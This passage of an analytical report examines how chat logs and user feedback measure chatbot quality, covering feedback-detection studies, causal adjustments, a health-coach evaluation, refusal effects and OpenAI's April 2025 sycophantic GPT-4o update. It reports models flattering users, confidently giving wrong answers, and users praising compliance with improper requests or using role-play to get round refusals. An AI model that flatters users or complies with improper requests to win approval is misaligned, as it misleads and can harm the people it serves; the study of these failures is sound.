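These shares are much higher than the 12% of conversations in which Wang and colleagues' automatic procedure found dissatisfaction, probably in part because Liu and colleagues count many requests for changes as negative feedback. Another reason is their choice of conversations. Those from LMSYS came from an earlier dataset of messages that contained feedback, and all 34 from WildChat had at least two user messages, although most WildChat conversations have only one.

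The rise in later turns doesn't necessarily mean that the responses got worse. Users who got a good answer the first time may have left, so those still writing after five messages are more likely to have a difficult task or a poor answer. A few long conversations can also dominate the count. The 86 late messages from WildChat came from at most 29 conversations.

### Detecting feedback automatically

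Labelling millions of conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for feedback. When they gave it short excerpts that each ended in a reaction, it found 69% of the feedback with no false alarms. With whole conversations, it found only 35.9%, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

In the test behind the second result, about 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagged messages were slightly less likely than average to contain any. Labelling every message as feedback would have been correct about 67% of the time, while GPT-4o mini was correct 42% of the time. Its accuracy was higher, at 55%, when asked to separate positive, negative and absent feedback.

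GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. Performance also depends on the task. *WildFeedback* compared GPT-4 with four expert annotators on 50 conversations and found that about 73% of the signs of satisfaction it detected were correct (precision), and that it detected about 73% of those the experts had found (recall). Even a better detector, though, could only find feedback that users chose to write.

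### Praise for improper answers

The finding by Liu and colleagues most relevant to harm is that, in both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. From each collection, they took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones, then scored them with Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is.

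The researchers read some of the exchanges and found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests, often in LMSYS as part of an attempt to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. A user who writes "Great, keep going" after the first half of a harmful answer is giving positive feedback and asking for the second half.

A user who asks for help harassing a former partner may be satisfied with the reply, and the former partner is not in the conversation to object.

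Even occasional praise of this kind could distort training. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 ordinary requests and complies with 50 improper ones. Users praise 50 of the ordinary answers (5%) and 10 of the improper ones (20%). Improper answers then make up about 5% of all answers but 17% of the praised ones. A developer who trained the model to imitate praised answers would teach it to comply with improper requests.

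The measured difference may be unreliable because Liu and colleagues seem to have used their automatic detector to find the praised prompts. In the test on whole conversations, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. If the wrongly labelled prompts were like random ones, the true difference between praised and random prompts would be almost four times as large as the measured one. But the detector might also mislabel, say, excited messages in a sexual role-play as praise, which could create a difference where none exists.

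Perspective also scored the prompts rather than the responses. A toxic prompt can get a harmless answer, and a polite request for dangerous instructions may not look toxic. The examples the researchers read are therefore more informative than the scores. They show that users sometimes praise improper answers, but not how often.

Refusals can't explain much of the negative feedback. They made up about 2.5% of the responses the researchers sampled from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat, with no meaningful difference between praised, criticised and random exchanges. With so few refusals, a moderate difference between the groups would be hard to detect, so this result is consistent with the examples of users praising compliance.

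### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One approach, KTO, made praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. The other approaches trained the models on GPT-4o mini's new answers, either to random prompts or to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version, GPT-4o mini also saw the original answer and the complaint.

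GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the results for models trained on data from WildChat. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
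| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which required only random prompts. Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but clearly lower scores on WildBench than the other new answers did. With training data from LMSYS, complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely, which would lower its WildBench score.

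The researchers also compared the new answers directly, using a reward model, which is software trained to predict which answer people would prefer. For LMSYS prompts, the answer written with the complaint scored higher than the one written without it only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than chance. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy source of training data.

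### The 2026 reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback was useful and the automatic grading was at fault. To test this on answers with known errors, they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had another model plant four different errors in each answer, such as removing a crucial step or swapping cause and effect, and write a short user complaint explaining how to fix each error.

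Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which of the two revisions was better. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so the judge should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

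| Errors | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

Feedback helped both models on both kinds of data. Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no reason given, raised Qwen's success rate on planted errors from 49.2% to 59.5%. But for real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash had resolved only with feedback, the judge chose the unfixed answer 62.8% of the time.

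The judge could detect the planted errors when nothing else had changed, choosing the original answer over the faulty one at least 96% of the time. But a revision changes many things at once, and revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, such as better formatting. The judge seems to have favoured them for these changes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that a model may overlook the same errors when judging as when revising. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors that it could also fix without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only with feedback. This matters for developers who use one AI model to check another for harmful mistakes, because both models may miss the same errors. A user who complains with a leaflet in hand supplies information that neither model has.

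### Weak points in the reply

The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. When a person checked whether revisions had addressed the feedback, their agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real complaints, based on 63 cases. The figures of 89% and 70% depend on those checks, as does the claim that the judge chose badly, because the checks determined which answer it should have chosen. The evidence for a blind spot therefore comes mainly from the planted errors, where the blind spot was smaller.

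The test's design also favours revisions made with feedback. Only one of the two revisers reads the complaint, and the checker then assesses whether each revision dealt with it. This is fair for planted errors, where the complaint is correct, but a real user may be wrong. If a patient insists that a safe dose is too low and the model raises it, the revision has addressed the complaint but made the answer dangerous. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing a real complaint does not guarantee a better answer, and call this measure an approximation.

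About half of the real feedback was useful only to the person who gave it. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but a vegan recipe isn't better for everyone who asks about pasta. A model classed 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to anyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The researchers filtered out the user-specific feedback, so a developer who trained on all complaints might see less benefit.

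### What the two papers dispute

Both research teams accept that complaints contain information about what users want, but they disagree about how to tell whether using it produces a better answer. Liu and colleagues relied on automatic preferences for the whole answer, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked whether a particular problem had gone away.

Both sets of results can be true. The figures for real complaints imply that, in about two-thirds of cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem both with and without feedback. In those cases, a judge could reasonably prefer the answer written without feedback because it was clearer or more complete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues make the same point, which is why they looked separately at cases where only one answer fixed the problem.

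Their criticism applies best to the comparisons that Liu and colleagues made with a reward model, and it's less clear whether it explains the training results. GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench and could have been biased, but a general bias against feedback would not raise scores on one and lower them on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models.

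The reply is encouraging for measuring harm from errors that users notice. A specific complaint, such as a patient quoting the leaflet, is worth investigating even if an automated judge flags no problem with the answer. But both papers start from messages in which users reacted, so neither can estimate how many other patients received the same wrong dose and said nothing.

### ChatGPT's good-to-bad ratio

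OpenAI has applied the next-message method on a far larger scale. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard used automatic classifiers to study a representative sample of conversations without anyone reading them. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*, the researchers labelled each interaction "good", "bad" or "unknown" based on the user's follow-up message.

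By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, and the ratio had been rising, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for self-expression, at seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

Differences between follow-up messages in personal and technical conversations don't show that ChatGPT is better at personal conversation. Programmers often find out within a minute that the code doesn't run, and their next message may say so, while someone who asks for advice about a marriage may not learn for months whether it was good. People may also thank a chatbot more readily in a personal conversation than when they want technical help.

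The labels may also be unreliable. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, reports that the researchers checked their classifiers against human labels for only 149 WildChat conversations. The human annotators' kappa was 0.46 for conversation topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.13 means that the annotators agreed on about 57% of the labels, and the kappa of 0.74 in Liu and colleagues' study means agreement on 87%.

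Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if one label is very common. For example, if two annotators each choose "unknown" 90% of the time and split the rest at random, they will agree about 82% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.13 would then mean 84% agreement. But that agreement would not make the ratio reliable, because the ratio uses only the rarer good and bad labels, where the annotators would be disagreeing.

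A rising ratio might still mean that ChatGPT improved, since random labelling errors would be unlikely to produce a steady trend. However, its users and their reasons for using it were also changing. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total over the period Chatterji and colleagues studied. If people react more warmly in casual conversations, the ratio could rise without any change in the responses. Comparing conversations on the same topics over time would remove some of this effect, but it would not account for changes in how willing users are to complain.

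### Responses with no next message

The last response in a conversation has no follow-up message, so the log doesn't show how the user reacted to it. This affects many responses because most conversations are short. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that 63% contained only one user message. If the other 37% had five responses each, 40% of all responses would have no follow-up.

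Statisticians distinguish between reasons for missing data because some distort the results less than others. If a user's battery dies, the missing reaction is unrelated to the response. If people who ask about drugs send follow-ups half as often as people who ask about code, an analyst can count each drug follow-up twice to restore the balance. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with the propensity now being the chance that the user writes back. It works if, among people with similar questions, those who write back have the same opinions of the responses as those who leave.

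A user's opinion of the response probably affects whether they write back. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not. If 10% of the satisfied users say thank you and 20% of the dissatisfied ones complain, the log contains 80 good reactions and 40 bad ones, a ratio of two to one. A year later, half of those who would have complained leave for a rival chatbot instead. The log now contains 80 good reactions and 20 bad ones, so the ratio has doubled to four to one even though satisfaction hasn't changed. Weighting can't fix this, because the log doesn't show which of the silent users were dissatisfied.

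Some older evidence suggests that follow-up messages are much more useful for judging a reply when users are willing to comment on it. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that predicted whether a user was satisfied with a chatbot's reply. On data from people who had to explain what was wrong with each bad reply, giving the classifier the user's next message raised its balanced accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On data from ordinary users, who could ignore a bad reply, the next message raised a similar score only from 65% to 71%. The researchers hadn't trained the classifier on the second dataset, which probably explains part of the gap.

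Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many failures leave no visible sign. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label each of the 100,000 conversations, after excluding immediate refusals and those that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The model identified failures in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A developer who looked only for complaints would miss most of the failures.

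One-message conversations account for some of this, since their users had no later message in which to complain. But half of the failures in longer conversations were also invisible. These include what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. The patient who believes the wrong dose would be an example. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer immediately.

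The exact percentages depend on Claude's judgement. GPT-5.4 agreed well with Claude on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible (kappa 0.84), but both models were reading the same short summary of possible warning signs. When each read the conversations themselves, the kappa fell to 0.62. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation, which is hard to tell apart from a satisfied user leaving. A failure is also not necessarily harmful, since an essay that misses the user's point may waste only a few minutes of their time.

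To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 prompts from one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the invisibility is not, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not have complained about them.

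A developer could fill some of the gaps by contacting a random sample of users, including those who left after one response, and asking whether the answer was good. If most of them replied, this would give a much better estimate of satisfaction than the messages in the log. It would also detect cases like the patient who noticed the wrong dose and phoned a pharmacist. It would probably miss errors that users hadn't noticed, because a patient still taking the wrong dose would be likely to say that the answer was fine.

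## A health coach: correcting chat logs for confounding

Even a complete record of who rephrased, complained or left would not show whether the responses were the reason. Question difficulty can confound a comparison of how users react to different responses, because hard questions tend to get different responses from easy ones and also frustrate people more.

Suppose an assistant answers 2,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. It usually gives short responses to easy questions and long responses to hard ones.

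| Questions | Short responses | Rephrased after short | Long responses | Rephrased after long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Hard | 200 | 100 (50%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 330 (33%) |

Users rephrased less often after long responses than after short ones, on both easy and hard questions. But most of the long responses answered hard questions, so their overall rephrasing rate was higher, at 33% compared with 18% for short responses. A developer who saw only the overall rates might decide to shorten the long responses.

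### Confounders in chat

Difficulty is the only confounder in this example, but real logs have many. The user's preferences can be one, as when readers who like concise prose choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries more favourably, an example from *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026). The type of task can be another. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of an open-ended conversation, even if they liked it. A developer who treated copying as a sign of quality would favour whatever style the assistant uses for factual questions.

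The model version can also be a confounder. If a new version writes longer responses and makes fewer errors, users will complain less about long responses even if length makes no difference.

The stage of the conversation is harder to correct for, because users help to create it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation, while the troll makes it worse. A researcher who compared calm conversations with heated ones would partly be comparing therapists with trolls, even though the experiment assigned people to chatbots at random.

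### Three ways to adjust

The simplest remedy is to compare responses within groups of similar questions and then average the results across groups. If every question in the example had received a long response, users would have rephrased 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 22.5% overall. With short responses, they would have rephrased 30% overall.

This becomes impractical with many confounders, because few groups contain enough responses of both kinds. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't require groups. The propensity is now the chance that a question received a long response, which was 20% for easy questions and 80% for hard ones. Each long response to an easy question therefore counts 5 times, and each long response to a hard one counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of rephrasings is 10 × 5 + 320 × 1.25 = 450, and dividing by 2,000 questions gives 22.5% again.

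The doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, which predicts how users will react to a response. It starts from the prediction for every question and corrects it wherever the log contains a long response:

estimate = average of [prediction + L × (outcome − prediction) / propensity]

Here L is 1 if the response was long and 0 if it was short, and the outcome is 1 if the user rephrased and 0 if not.

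Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts that users will rephrase after 33% of long responses, whether the question is easy or hard. For the 200 easy questions with long responses, it predicts 66 rephrasings when there were 10, an error of −56. For the 800 hard ones, it predicts 264 when there were 320, an error of +56. Weighting these errors by 5 and 1.25 gives −280 + 70 = −210. Dividing by all 2,000 questions lowers the estimate by 10.5 points, from 33% to the correct 22.5%.

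The estimator also works if the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, because there are no errors to weight. If the developer used the poor outcome model and also assumed a propensity of 50% for every question, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would stay at 33%. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proved that the remaining bias is the average product of the two models' errors. If the predictions are 10 points too high and the propensities are off by 10%, the bias is about one point. In tests on nine datasets with known answers, the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from inverse propensity weighting alone.

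### What the adjustments require

All three methods require the log to record the confounders. If the developer didn't know which questions were hard, each method would give the raw figures of 33% and 18%. The name "doubly robust" can be misleading, because the estimator can still be accurate if one of its two models is badly fitted, but not if a confounder is missing, since that affects both models.

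Every kind of question must also have had some chance of getting every kind of response, a condition called overlap. If the assistant had answered every hard question at length, the log would contain no evidence about short responses to hard questions.

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can receive different responses, which seems to make them well suited to this. But Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* that this randomness often changes only the wording of the advice. They therefore sort responses into a small number of types, each with a reasonable chance of appearing. Conversation histories cause a similar problem because, as Fresh and Shin note, each one may be effectively unique, leaving nothing to compare it with.

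Fresh and Shin also stress that features of a message occur together. Long responses may contain more warnings and examples, so even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would not isolate the effect of length.

When important confounders are missing, a small randomised experiment can help. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that, under certain assumptions, a developer can estimate how well several models would perform by combining such an experiment with the models' new responses to stored prompts. The ordinary log is optional but can reduce random error. In a test on news summaries with simulated logs, 2,000 logged ratings improved the choice of model when there were only 20 randomised ratings, but not when there were 200. The proof covers single responses rather than whole conversations.

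### The health coach study

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied weighting and the doubly robust estimator to a health coach based on the language model Qwen3. Seven students uploaded data from Apple's Health app and discussed it with the coach, which could run code, search the web, and send emails and reminders. The log covers 350 turns in 23 sessions, and the students gave the coach's response one to five stars in 280 of those turns.

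Responses that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, and the others averaged 4.38. The coach may have used tools for harder requests, so this gap doesn't show that students disliked the tools. Conversation stage is another possible confounder. Tool use peaked at 70% between the fifth and tenth turns and dropped to 26% from the fifteenth turn onward, while average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth onward.

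The researchers estimated how the coach would have performed under each of four rules: never use tools, always use them, use them when simple triggers applied, or use triggers adjusted for the student's health literacy (their ability to find and use health information).

The system had not recorded how likely the coach was to use a tool on each turn, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to predict the coach's choice of tool and style from the conversation and the student's characteristics. They treated these predictions as propensities. The predicted probabilities for tools differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true propensity is 20% and an error of that size raises the estimate to 36%, a response that should count 5 times counts only 2.8 times.

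The study's objective score is 1 when a tool works, −1 when it fails and 0 when the coach uses none, plus a small engagement score for qualities such as speed and clarity. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the objective score with inverse propensity weighting. For satisfaction, they used the doubly robust estimator with a further correction for unrated turns. The total combines these scores, weighting satisfaction more heavily for students with low health literacy and tool results more heavily for those with high literacy.

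| Rule | Objective score | Satisfaction | Total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use tools | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple triggers | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Triggers adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using tools has the highest total, but it does worse than never using them on both the objective score and satisfaction. Its advantage therefore depends on how the researchers weighted the parts. The interval for its total barely excludes zero and overlaps the interval for never using tools. The study gives no interval for the difference between the two totals.

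Some estimates also look implausible. Tools worked about 81% of the time in the log, so a coach that always used them should average about 0.62 from tool results alone, but its estimated objective score is only 0.229. Either the engagement score, which is meant to be small, lowered it by about 0.4, or the weights gave a few failures a lot of influence. The satisfaction figures are in standard deviations. If zero is the average logged rating, students would be much less satisfied under all four rules than they were with the actual coach, which seems unlikely.

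Ozolcer and Bae also divided the students by health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope with problems). The table shows how the estimates change if the coach always uses tools instead of never using them.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
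| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

More tool use raised the objective score but lowered satisfaction for students who were high on both measures and for those low on both. If this effect is real, a developer who tracked only satisfaction would remove tools that were working.

But with seven students in four groups, at least one group had no more than one student, so a whole row may reflect one person's taste. The researchers calculated intervals for the totals but not for the groups. They did this by resampling sessions, which doesn't account for similarities between sessions from the same student. They acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions, and the study is best read as a demonstration of the method.

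When the paper says that heavy tool use "harms" some groups, it means that their estimated scores fell. Nobody measured the students' health, and the objective score doesn't cover the quality of the advice. A code run counts as a success if it produces a properly labelled chart or table from the right data, even if the coach then draws a dangerous conclusion from the result.

Ozolcer and Bae report, under the heading of implicit feedback, that "response time" had a correlation of −0.18 with ratings. They appear to mean the time the coach took to respond, not the time the student took to react, so this probably isn't a measure of user behaviour. Responses that took under 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took over 30 seconds averaged 3.98. Students may have disliked waiting, or slow responses may have been more likely to involve tools or difficult requests.

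### Do refusals make users leave?

In a much larger study, Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) used the public logs WildChat and LMSYS to estimate whether users are less likely to write again after a chatbot refuses their first request. To adjust for confounding, he relied on chance differences in how models respond to the same prompt. For example, ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 began with an identical request for a story based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused nine times and complied once.

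Kireyev used the doubly robust estimator to adjust for each prompt's content and its risk rating from an automatic moderation tool. For the chatbot Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after other responses. Adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points, with an interval that included zero. Most of the raw gap came from the prompts, since people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever response they get.

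Other effects remained after adjustment. Refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced the share of users who wrote again by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 28.3). Seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data showed a significant drop, and the other six showed no clear effect.

The GPT-3.5 results show why repeated users matter. Refusals seemed to make users 8 points more likely to continue. Treating every conversation as independent gave an interval of 6 to 10 points, but allowing for people who appeared many times widened it to −6 to 22 points.

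Refused and answered requests also often overlapped too little. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, often so predictably that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely. There may also be hidden confounders, such as wording typical of attempts to get round safety rules. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden confounder would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but the other seven results are less robust.

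### Causing a behaviour and causing harm

Suppose the estimate for GPT-4 is right, and refusals did make some users leave. Some of them may have wanted instructions for hurting someone, and others may have needed urgent medical advice. The refusal could have prevented harm in the first case and caused it in the second, but the estimate would count both the same way, as users who left.

A follow-up message is no easier to interpret. Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages that followed refusals. Of those with any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tactics such as role-play to get round the refusal. Most of these messages were therefore further attempts to get what the model had refused to give.

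Medical researchers have met this problem with surrogate outcomes, which they measure in place of the outcome they care about. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because such heartbeats were associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

Something similar could happen if a developer makes an assistant sound more confident. Suppose the assistant recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller to 100 patients with weak kidneys. If its wording is cautious, 30 object and 70 take the dose, compared with 10 and 90 if its wording is confident. An analyst who adjusted for every confounder would correctly conclude that the confident wording reduced objections, but that wording would also have led 20 more patients to take the wrong dose.

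*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate could mislead. First, might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Second, might a confounder explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome? Third, might the treatment change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others?

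All three apply to chat. Some patients would never object, and confident wording might persuade them to take a wrong dose. Anxious patients might object more often and also have worse health, whatever the assistant tells them. Clearer wording might reduce objections only among patients who already had the right dose, without helping those who had the wrong one.

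## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a randomised test that favoured a withdrawn model

Users' reactions can mislead a developer even when a randomised test has removed confounding. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The test users liked the update, and the company released it to everyone. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

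### A new reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of users.

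A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal was reasonable to try. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a flattering response loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the total is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 = −0.5, and training discourages flattery. If the two signals have equal weight, the total is +0.5, and training encourages it.

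OpenAI says only that each change, though it had looked beneficial by itself, may have contributed. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. An A/B test of the finished update couldn't have identified the cause, because it compares whole versions of a model rather than the individual changes between them.

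### The test and the launch

OpenAI ran the A/B test on a small number of users and measured thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts also looked good, but none of its pre-launch checks measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over these impressions.

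OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. It restored a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. The rollback therefore reduced the sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

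Test users liked the model, and the test may have measured the average reaction correctly even though the update drew many complaints after its release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week. If one user in 10,000 complained publicly, there would be 50,000 complaints, but a test on 20,000 people would include only about two such users. The complaints therefore don't show that the average user disliked the update.

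### What random assignment establishes

Random assignment removes confounding for any outcome that the developer records. If OpenAI had measured harm in both groups, the test could have estimated the update's effect on harm. OpenAI instead measured approval and use, which could have risen because the answers were more useful or more flattering.

The thumbs ratings were an especially weak check because OpenAI had also used thumbs in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them in a test, whether or not it has become more helpful. The hearts in Meta's test were a weak check for the same reason.

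Search engineers had already seen a randomised test favour an obviously worse product. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bug caused both increases, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison.

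Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so a change to the search engine can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. If bad results cut this to 9 sessions but raise the queries per session to 2.5, the total rises to 22.5, even though people are coming back less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a search engine mainly by sessions per user, because they assume that satisfied users return.

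This is a sensible measure for search, where users can usually tell whether they have succeeded. But it is similar to the daily return rate that favoured HH, and someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may return because the chatbot took their side, without knowing whether its advice was good.

### Was the test too small, too short or too coarse?

OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of test users or a margin of error, so the preference for HH could in principle have been due to chance. But a larger test with the same measures would only have estimated approval more precisely.

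The size of a test matters more when the harm is rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later analysis in which OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If that were the rate under the old version and a new version doubled it, a developer with 10,000 users in each group would expect 7 cases and 14 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 users in each group, the developer would expect 70 and 140, which is a clear difference. Even then, someone would have to look for these signs in the conversations, because thumbs ratings don't measure them.

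The test may also have been too short. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides some support for this, as participants found warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed. However, the reported rise in daily return suggests the appeal of HH lasted beyond a single conversation.

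A longer experiment gives further reason to doubt that time alone would have helped. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, in a three-week study. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions.

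The sycophantic group consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. If the effect is real, the researchers found a harm by asking about life outside the chat, while three weeks of approval ratings would still have favoured the sycophantic chatbot.

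The remaining possibility is that the measures were too coarse. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, which could mean several things. Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a ten-point scale would only have measured approval more finely. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy evaluations suggests that it needed a different kind of measurement.

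OpenAI's account is therefore good evidence that approval was the wrong target, but it doesn't show how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't count the people it left worse off either. They found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't attribute these cases to the update, which was available for only a few days.

### Experiments on flattering advice

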